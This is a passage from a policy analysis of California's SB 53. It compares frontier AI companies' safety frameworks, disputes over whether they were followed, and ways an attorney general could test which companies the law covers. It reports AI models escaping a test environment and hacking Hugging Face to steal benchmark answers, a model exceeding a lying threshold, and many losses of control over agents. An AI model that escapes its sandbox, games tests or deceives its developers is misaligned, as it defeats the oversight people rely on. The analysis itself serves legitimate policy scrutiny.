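| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2025 | Nothing; older than the act |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 2025 | Nothing; older than the act |
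| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 2025 | Nothing; older than the act |

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Anthropic posted the framework on a portal where readers at first could not easily download it or copy its text. Posting it this way probably still counts as publishing, but makes later versions harder to compare.

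OpenAI's position is the clearest. The company identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act and names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the entity responsible for compliance. xAI's claim that its framework "complies with" the act is a slightly weaker acknowledgment of coverage, since a company can comply with a law that does not bind it. But xAI also copies the act's definition of catastrophic risk, and few readers would take the claim as a denial of coverage.

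Google leaves open whether its safety framework is the one SB 53 requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) never discusses the act, although a footnote links to Anthropic's post about complying with it. Some of the text closely fits the act, such as the promise of a yearly review and a test for "substantial modification". In Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, welcomed the lack of a separate compliance document. Keeping all the company's promises in one place makes them easier to find, but nobody outside Google can be sure this is the document the attorney general could enforce.

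Meta had updated its framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's regular assessment of developers. The table uses the version listed in November 2025 in the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so it must find another way to show that it complies with European law, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. Outsiders cannot learn from the four older policies whether these companies think SB 53 covers them.

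### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the same statutory questions in quite different detail.

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google, April 2026 | xAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold for cyberattacks | The model alone finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack | The model helps enough with major attacks to add harm "at severe scale" | None yet |
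| Internal use | Risk process applies "in some cases" | Review of high-risk uses by models past certain thresholds | Review before "extensive rollout" |
| Outside assessors | OpenAI "may" consult them | Google involves them "as needed" | xAI "may" give them unredacted documents |
| Who can accept a risk | An internal group advises; details are in a voluntary policy | "The appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |

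xAI is the only one of the three to set numerical limits for release, but it had none for cyberattacks. The company reported that outside testers had found its models weaker than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, and it therefore relied on training the models to refuse clearly criminal requests. That may have been reasonable in December 2025. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and a large autonomous cyberattack is one of the dangers the act lists.

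OpenAI and Google describe capabilities in words. OpenAI's middle tier for biological weapons covers a model that gives a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Its staff decide whether a model has reached a tier by making a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, including test scores. This avoids relying on a single test, which a model can pass or fail for irrelevant reasons. But an attorney general who wanted to prove that OpenAI had misjudged a tier would have to challenge its overall judgment, which is much harder than pointing to a score.

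Google's treatment of internal use is the most specific. Google defines a high-risk internal deployment as one that could enable severe harm, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. If a model has passed the relevant threshold, Google's governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before employees can use it in these ways. However, Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders, and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to guard against misuse by its own staff.

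OpenAI's process for internal use is narrower than SB 53's wording. The act requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only for that risk, and only "in some cases", which its document does not define. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen would seem to fall outside the process. OpenAI could respond that the act requires a description of its approach, and that it has given one.

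The act requires a framework to explain when a changed model needs a new assessment, and the three companies also differ on this. Google requires one only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Weakening the safety filter on an otherwise unchanged model would therefore not require a new assessment. OpenAI considers an update when it has reason to think the basis for accepting a model's risk no longer holds, but it limits that rule to models subject to the EU AI Act. xAI's December framework seems to have had no rule, and its June version added only optional triggers.

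The clearest exception is in xAI's framework, which allows a release if its expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. It gives the sensible example of a model that is good at hacking, which might help defenders more than attackers if only trusted customers can use it. But the framework does not specify who must approve an exception, and it does not require xAI to record one.

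Google has a less visible exception. When judging whether a release is safe enough, it may consider whether a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. The exception also goes further than SB 53, which excludes risks from information available elsewhere only if the source is not a foundation model.

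Google's governance section is three sentences long. It mentions defined responsibilities, reviews and escalation procedures but names no committee or officer. The GovAI reviewer asked who could block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI names more bodies, including a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversees material changes to the framework, but it refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary policy for details of who approves a release. It is uncertain whether that reference makes the appendix binding under SB 53.

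OpenAI's document is also the public summary of a longer framework that the company maintains under the EU's code of practice. The code gives European regulators access to the full version, but officials in California, where OpenAI is based, have no procedure for requesting it.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, lists the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, although no state agency has the power to make it. AEI's October report defends a light approach, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The first year's documents support that view in one respect, because critics could quote the companies' own words back to them. They also show that three companies could each present a document as finished, even though the documents differed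 greatly in detail.

### Studies that scored the documents

Researchers have scored these frameworks against stricter standards than SB 53's, but no published study appears to have scored them against the law's ten topics.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Its 65 weighted criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. They were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the December 2025 version, scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

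A low score on this scale is not evidence of a violation. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe what it does, whereas a nuclear operator has to show a regulator that a plant is safe enough. A framework could score 10 percent and still address all ten topics. The study predates the documents that Google and OpenAI published in 2026. The 52 percent figure is probably its most useful, because it suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

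The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The index rated Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credited the company with committing to outside audits.

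SB 53 requires none of the three missing features. Lawmakers could have required all three with little burden on companies that already had them. They removed the audit requirement from the bill and never proposed the others in a form courts could easily enforce.

There is even less evidence on transparency reports. Abraham and Bucknall's study of nine companies covered updates rather than the items SB 53 lists. A researcher could check the seven basic items for one model in an afternoon. Checking the summaries of risk assessments would take longer, because the researcher would have to compare each one with the tests the framework promised.

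### How the frameworks changed during the year

Google's April update is a useful test of the duty to justify material changes to a framework. It added lower thresholds that trigger action before a model becomes severely dangerous, raised the recommended protection for model weights, and merged two risk categories. Google lists six changes at the end of the document but gives a reason only for the stronger security, which is meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. Frontier Risk noted that this was the first version published without a press release.

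If this document is Google's SB 53 framework and the other changes were material, Google had to give the public a reason for those too, unless it gave one elsewhere. Most of the changes made the framework stricter, so few people would object to them. The missing reasons are the reverse of the problem Zhu found in other revisions, where companies explained their changes but did not list all of them.

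OpenAI's new framework raised a different problem because it left out some commitments from the company's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) explained in its announcement that the older policy remained the foundation and that the new document applied the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The announcement did not list the omitted commitments. One of them, a promise to halt development of a model that reached the highest level of danger, became important in July.

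OpenAI promised to publish a changelog with reasons whenever it materially updates the new framework. By September 10, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company policies, had detected only formatting changes to the web page that introduces the framework, which is a separate file.

The most disputed revision of the year was to a document that SB 53 may not govern. On February 24, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions consisted of "if-then" commitments, which required stronger safeguards for a model with a given dangerous capability. The new version begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with rules for outside review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

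Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the rewrite as a failure that current laws cannot address, and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse part of it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. The company did not make the change quietly, and it keeps a changelog with its policy. But it probably had no duty to explain the change, because it had designated a different document as its legal framework. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

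To find out what Anthropic or OpenAI has legally promised, a reader has to check at least two documents and work out which one contains each promise. SB 53 does not forbid separating binding from voluntary commitments, and the separation is defensible because a company might refuse to publish ambitious goals if it could be fined for missing them. But a company can also move a commitment from the binding document to the voluntary one, or never put it in the binding one, without anyone having to point that out.

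### Whether developers followed their own frameworks

The first known case of a developer exceeding a published limit predates the law. In August 2025 xAI adopted its 50 percent limit on how often a model lies in the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Model Republic. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic replied that a model acting on a user's computer poses more risk of loss of control. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

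xAI kept the same limit in its December 2025 framework, so a similar release would now expose it to a penalty. It could rely on the passage that lets expected benefits outweigh a benchmark for some types of release. Since the framework does not require xAI to record such a decision, the attorney general might struggle to establish whether anyone had made it before the release or only after the complaint.

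The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this category required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

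OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

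Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in a worldwide comparison of how long AI systems can work unaided, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans, can change them, and must only follow them and describe them honestly.

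OpenAI's weakest point is that it applied caution unevenly. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledged no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated it as high anyway. On autonomy, the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests, but it concluded that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading.

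The legal case is less certain. A court would first have to decide which document was OpenAI's framework, since the company did not publish its dedicated one until May. The Preparedness Framework is the most likely candidate, and Nolan does not report OpenAI arguing otherwise. The court would then have to decide whether the safety report clarified the framework or changed it, because only a material change would have needed its own justification within 30 days. The act would protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance if they were made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for breaking a framework.

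Nolan estimated that the fines could reach millions of dollars. The maximum fine for one breach by one release is $1 million, so that estimate assumes several violations. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute resumed in July over a more serious incident. OpenAI disclosed that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then breached the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had reached "critical", the highest category in the Preparedness Framework.

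A model can reach that category in two ways. The first is to find and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Johnston acknowledged that the breach might not meet this test, because nobody had shown that the models could find the most severe flaws. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal. The evidence for this is stronger: according to Johnston, the models worked through a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target or that the strategy was not new.

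OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the category. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Johnston also returned to the February argument and said that models that had operated independently for days plainly had long-range autonomy, so the missing safeguards should now apply. That is a fair point about the July models, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

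OpenAI's May framework, written for SB 53, affects the legal position. Its highest cyber tier is worded almost the same as "critical" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but the commitments differ. In the 2025 document, OpenAI pledged to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the new framework, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but has no express duty to stop developing it. The attorney general could argue that the new framework implies a pause, because it allows continued development where the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI's public pledge to halt was a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

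Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the act has no systematic way to check compliance. In both OpenAI disputes, outsiders relied mainly on what the company had published. They could see that the safety report did not describe the February safeguards, but not what OpenAI had done internally.

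Officials responded more forcefully to the July incident than to the February complaint. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI and alleged that it had run an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Most of those states have no frontier AI law to enforce. California has one, but Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

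## 2026: how an attorney general could find a developer that wrongly counts itself out

Both disputes over OpenAI's framework began with outsiders reading what OpenAI had published. If a developer wrongly decides that the law does not cover it, it publishes nothing, so an attorney general has no document to compare with its conduct. The attorney general has to start by estimating how much compute the company used and how much it earned, and by identifying who might know those figures.

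Errors about compute and revenue leave different evidence. A lab that undercounts its compute may treat itself as outside the law altogether. A lab that counts its compute correctly but undercounts its revenue is still a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report with each model it releases. If that report has the seven basic items but no summaries of risk assessments, and the lab's website has no framework, the lab evidently thinks it is in the lower tier. An official then needs to check only its revenue.

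### Estimating compute from outside

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI prefers to calculate it from the model's size and training data, according to its *Estimation*. Otherwise it uses the chips and the length of the training run, typically assuming 30 to 50 percent utilization. When it has neither set of facts, it fits a curve to the test scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its scores.

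Suppose a lab tells investors that it trained a model on 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days. At 30 percent utilization the total is 9.3 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold of 10^26, and at 50 percent it is 1.6 × 10^26, above it. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates exactly, but not the utilization, could not tell whether the law covers the lab.

Test scores are a weaker guide to training compute. Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute by hiding each figure and predicting it from the rest. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the actual total was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on the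 compute they use at that stage. This excludes most of the leading models of 2026.

If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 either way, a model estimated at anywhere between 4 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 operations could be on either side of the 10^26 threshold. Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they might be, and the undecided range widens quickly as the possible error grows.

| Possible error either way | Estimates that leave coverage open | Chance that a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 is over |
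|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 | 77% |
| 3 times (Epoch's "Confident") | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 73% |
| 10 times ("Likely") | 10^25 to 10^27 | 61% |
| 31 times ("Speculative") | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | 58% |

Epoch intends each range to contain the true figure nine times in ten. The last column assumes that the 2.5 range does too, and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

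In a civil case the state only has to show that coverage is more likely than not, so an estimated 58 percent chance of coverage would technically be enough. But a judge is unlikely to rely on an estimate when the company's own logs contain the answer, so estimates are more useful for deciding which companies to question than for proving a case.

Epoch also counts compute somewhat differently from SB 53. It records fine-tuning separately, so an official would have to add that compute to the total. It includes a base model's compute even if another company trained the model, which fits only one of the two possible readings of the act.

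### How many models are over the threshold

Analysts disagreed about whether any model had passed the threshold when Newsom signed SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside estimates put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, no existing model met the threshold, which was "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. The same article estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both Brookings claims could be true only if those companies had already begun training models above the threshold, because a company that has neither trained nor started training a frontier model is not a frontier developer.

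Brookings was almost certainly wrong about the models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Epoch's mid-2025 list contained 33 models at or above 10^25 and gave figures for 25 of them. Two of those were over 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labeled the Claude figure speculative and thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If the estimates could be off by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, only Grok 3 was clearly over the threshold, and five models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, could have been on either side of it.

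The Carnegie pair's claim about xAI was well supported, but their claim about OpenAI was less so. Epoch's list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch thought GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. Reinforcement learning could have made up the difference. Nobody outside OpenAI settled the question, which stopped being important in May 2026, when OpenAI published what it identified as its SB 53 framework. Transformer also reported that estimates for one xAI run ranged from about 10^26 to 10^27, although it considered the higher figure dubious.

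The available numbers for late 2026 are mostly projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. The number of developers would be smaller because a few companies each release several models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released more than a year earlier, as having the largest known training run. Developers may have held back from larger runs or stopped giving outsiders enough information to estimate them.

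Epoch's projection counts only publicly known models. It would miss a model above the threshold that a developer trained for its own staff and never announced.

### Companies that outside estimates might put over

Every developer that a published estimate puts over both thresholds appears to have published a safety document. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Carnegie's writers and Epoch associated with models above 10^26, have all published frameworks for SB 53.

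Coverage of Meta and Microsoft is less certain. Brookings treated both as covered, but Epoch's list did not support this. It put Meta's largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 operations while the model was still in training, and it included no Microsoft model even though Epoch had reviewed Microsoft's releases. Both companies' safety policies predate SB 53 and don't settle whether they are covered. Either company could have trained a larger model since, or could honestly conclude that it has no frontier model.

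Moonshot may be the most interesting company to question, because outsiders cannot tell whether its K3.1 Pro passed the compute threshold, and its revenue is uncertain too. An attorney general would find it hard to compel answers, though, since Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

### Chips, electricity and spending

Hardware figures are better for ruling companies out than for showing that a law covers them. At 35 percent utilization, a lab would need about 37,000 chips, each running 10^15 operations a second, to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. With 2,000 such chips it would need four and a half years, so an official could rule it out. Large companies are harder to classify because their hardware shows only that they could have reached 10^26. Epoch estimates that the largest known data center, which Amazon built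 for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At the same utilization, it could reach 10^26 in under five days.

Epoch publishes estimates of how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division use. All five have published safety documents, so the best outside data covers the companies an attorney general is least likely to be looking for. Epoch also tracks data centers through satellite images and building permits, and that tracking might reveal a less prominent developer.

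Electricity use is another clue. Epoch estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' consumption by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. For 37,000 H100 chips at 700 watts each, that is about 51 megawatts. A utility would notice a new customer that size, and an attorney general could ask for the records. But meter readings don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and a lab that rents chips from a cloud company has no electricity bill for them.

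Spending has the same weakness. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. Such a total covers experiments and customer use as well as training, so an attorney general could not use it to work out the size of any one training run.

### Finding an error about revenue

A company's revenue appears in its accounts, bank records and tax returns, so more people outside the lab know it, but most of them cannot disclose it.

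Public companies publish audited accounts, which now include Anthropic's. If a lab belongs to a public company with sales in the billions, an attorney general can place the lab in the top tier after a few minutes with the parent's annual report. A private company that raises money usually files a short notice, Form D, with federal securities regulators. The form has a box for revenue, but the highest choice is "over $100 million" and companies may decline to answer. It can therefore suggest that a lab's own revenue is below $500 million, but never that it is above.

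Other companies' filings sometimes help. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus disclosed the huge sums that Anthropic, which was still private, was paying it for computing. These payments are a cost to the lab rather than revenue, but a lab that spends that much has either large sales or investors willing to fund large losses.

Tax returns would be the best source if an attorney general could use them. A company's California return has to give its total sales as well as its sales in the state, because California taxes the share of its income that matches its share of sales there. Related companies that run as a single business generally report together. But state law keeps returns confidential, with exceptions mainly for tax cases, and California courts usually let a party to a civil suit refuse to hand over its returns. The courts do not let it withhold the underlying accounts, so the attorney general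 would ask for those instead.

Press reports normally give a lab's annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This can sometimes show that a lab did not pass $500 million in a calendar year, but it cannot show that a lab did. A year's revenue is the average of its twelve annualized monthly figures, so it can never exceed the highest of them. If a lab's best month of 2026 is $400 million annualized, its revenue for the year was at most $400 million. This reasoning holds only if the lab counts partner sales in full and has no affiliates with revenue of their own.

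### Subpoenas and the suspicion they need

California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, demand documents, written answers and testimony before filing any suit, though SB 53 itself gives the attorney general no power to inspect a developer. In 1961 the California Supreme Court applied a low standard to these demands, holding that one is valid if the agency has authority over the subject, the request is specific enough and the information is relevant. The court relied on a 1950 US Supreme Court decision that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

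On that standard, the attorney general could ask any lab that does business in California for its largest model's compute and its revenue for the previous year, without evidence that the lab had made a mistake. A lab that refused would face a court order and then possible penalties for contempt.

New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the Executive Law. Courts there require authority, relevance and some factual basis for the inquiry. An outside estimate that a model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations would probably be enough of a factual basis, as would a tip from an employee. A company's absence from New York's list would be weak evidence on its own, because nearly all companies are missing from it.

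New York also has a procedure that starts outside court. The office that runs the register would have to decide, after a hearing, that a company is a large frontier developer before imposing the daily penalty for not filing under N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*. California has no such hearing, so the question would go first to a judge there.

A lawyer's memo concluding that SB 53 does not apply is probably privileged, but the facts behind it are not, so an investigator would need to ask for records of those facts. The useful records on compute are logs of which chips ran and when, the number format, the number of training tokens and the budgets that show what the company planned. In the example of the lab with 40,000 chips, a log showing 38 percent utilization would put the total at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. For revenue, the attorney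 general would need the accounts, a list of affiliates and any agreements on voting rights.

When a lab rents its chips, its cloud provider also has records of the computing power used and has little reason to misstate them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described this as an advantage of compute thresholds.

California's case against OpenAI shows what a subpoena can reveal. The state subpoenaed the company on September 30, 2026, and sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. However, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations,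 so a company can still make the process slow and expensive.

In that case the state knew which company to question because the attack on Hugging Face had become public. A training run that passes 10^26 operations harms nobody by itself, so the attorney general would have no similar event to show which company to ask. Perhaps a few dozen companies in the world could plausibly be covered, so the simplest approach would be to write to every one that does business in the state and ask for the two numbers. A lab could answer in a day, and one that wanted to hide that it was covered would have to lie to the attorney general, which is much more serious than failing to publish a safety framework.

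### Employees who know the numbers

An attorney general would most likely learn of a developer's error about its compute from someone inside the company. But SB 53's own whistleblower protections probably do not cover the engineer who schedules the chips or the accountant who totals the revenue, because they protect only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents.

Those employees depend on the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves, according to the text on AGORA. Winshell (2025) reported critics' disappointment with SB 53's narrower protections in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. For tips about coverage, though, the general law probably protects employees better, even safety staff, because SB 53's rules bind only frontier developers. If a safety researcher reports that the company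 has passed 10^26 operations and the real total is 9.8 × 10^25, the employer was never a frontier developer, so SB 53's protections never applied. Section 1102.5 covers every employer and requires only that the employee reasonably believe the law was violated.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to notify safety employees of their rights. Large ones must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A company that has wrongly counted itself out will not have taken these steps, so its employees would have to learn about the law and the attorney general's whistleblower hotline on their own.

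California's general whistleblower law does not normally protect independent contractors, who do a good deal of work in the AI industry. New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a suspected violation, although it usually expects them to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. The RAISE Act adds no further protection.

Few people may know enough to report. An engineer may see one training run but not the earlier one it built on, and finance staff may not know that $500 million has any legal meaning. The attorney general could make reports more likely, at little expense, by publishing a page that explains both tests and who is protected for reporting a mistake.

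### What other governments know

Several other offices will hold records that bear on coverage.

| Record | What it reveals | Whether California's attorney general can see it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's public list | Which companies accept that they are in the top tier | Yes, once New York publishes it |
| New York disclosure statements | Owners, offices and contacts | Only if New York shares them or the company does |
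| Notifications under the EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations | Not from Brussels as of right |
| Federal testing agreements | What a model can do | Not as of right |
| Summaries sent to California's Office of Emergency Services | Which companies accept the top tier in California | Unclear |

New York requires each filer to name a contact for inquiries from the New York office "or other governmental entities", so California could use that contact too. But a company that counts itself out in both states will be missing from the list of filers.

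The EU's records could be more revealing. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10^25 operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models that it considers a systemic risk, while protecting confidential business information. If a developer had a model on that list but had published nothing in California, the attorney general would have good reason to write and ask how far above 10^25 the model was. The figure given to the Commission might not be the right one for SB 53, because the EU counts the compute used to make synthetic data, which SB 53 does not mention. A model offered only outside the EU might never appear in these records.

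Federal testing agreements are less useful. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models for safety research. Those tests examine what a model can do, and a federal government that opposes state AI laws has little reason to help a state enforce one. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to federal agencies but cannot require those agencies to send anything back.

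The attorney general may not have unrestricted access to the records held by the Office of Emergency Services. The act lets the office share incident reports and safety employees' reports with other state agencies, but the clause does not mention the summaries of internal risk. An attorney general investigating coverage would still have a reasonable claim to at least the names of the companies that had sent those summaries.

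The attorney general can subpoena a company for its own copies of whatever it sent to the EU, New York or the federal government, without those governments' cooperation. Such requests would work best against a company that told one government it was above a threshold and told its own staff that California's law did not apply.

### The record to December 2026

Neither attorney general appears to have announced an investigation, a lawsuit or any guidance about whether a particular company is a frontier developer. Investigations often begin in private, so one may be under way.

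California's known activity concerns companies that have already accepted coverage. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). In its notice of the OpenAI subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice said it continues "to more broadly monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws". That monitoring could include checking for developers that have counted themselves out, but the department did not mention SB 53's thresholds in the notice.

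The November lawsuit will not settle any question about coverage. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's complaint relies on older laws that apply regardless of OpenAI's compute or revenue, so the court can decide the whole case without interpreting either threshold.

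The attorney general may already be running out of time to act on the earliest violations. From the start of 2027, a company that should have published a framework on January 1, 2026, and did not could argue that California's usual one-year limit for suing has passed. Each later missing document would have its own deadline for suing.

From January 1, 2027, Bonta's office must also publish yearly figures on the whistleblower reports it has reviewed. The figures will cover only reports from safety employees under SB 53, so they would not include an accountant's tip about the revenue threshold. New York's attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, which no company can violate before January 1, 2027.

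## Late 2026: proposals for the state to decide coverage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had already accepted that the act covered it, so the gap was in the act's definition of a critical safety incident, not in the company's judgment of its own status.

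A developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, and the attack hurt nobody. It must report a cyberattack by a model only if the harm reaches the scale of a catastrophic risk. The clause that fits best covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception. But it applies only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its models exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and that stealing test answers is weak evidence of a danger to dozens of lives.

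Senator Wiener, the law's author, gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" in his press release as examples of what developers would have to report, but did not mention the casualty and damage limits. People who knew the law only from that summary might have expected a report.

Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 in 2024 instead of vetoing it and accepting a narrower law. Wiener has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident in which a covered model acted on its own and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. But the bill also left each developer to work out whether it was covered.

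### Newsom's recommendations of November 18

In September Newsom issued an executive order that asked a group of experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with advice from four outsiders, among them Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, and from the Office of Emergency Services. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals:

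- The state would set baseline safety standards, and all AI companies would have to follow them.
- Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more safety incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting their models down.
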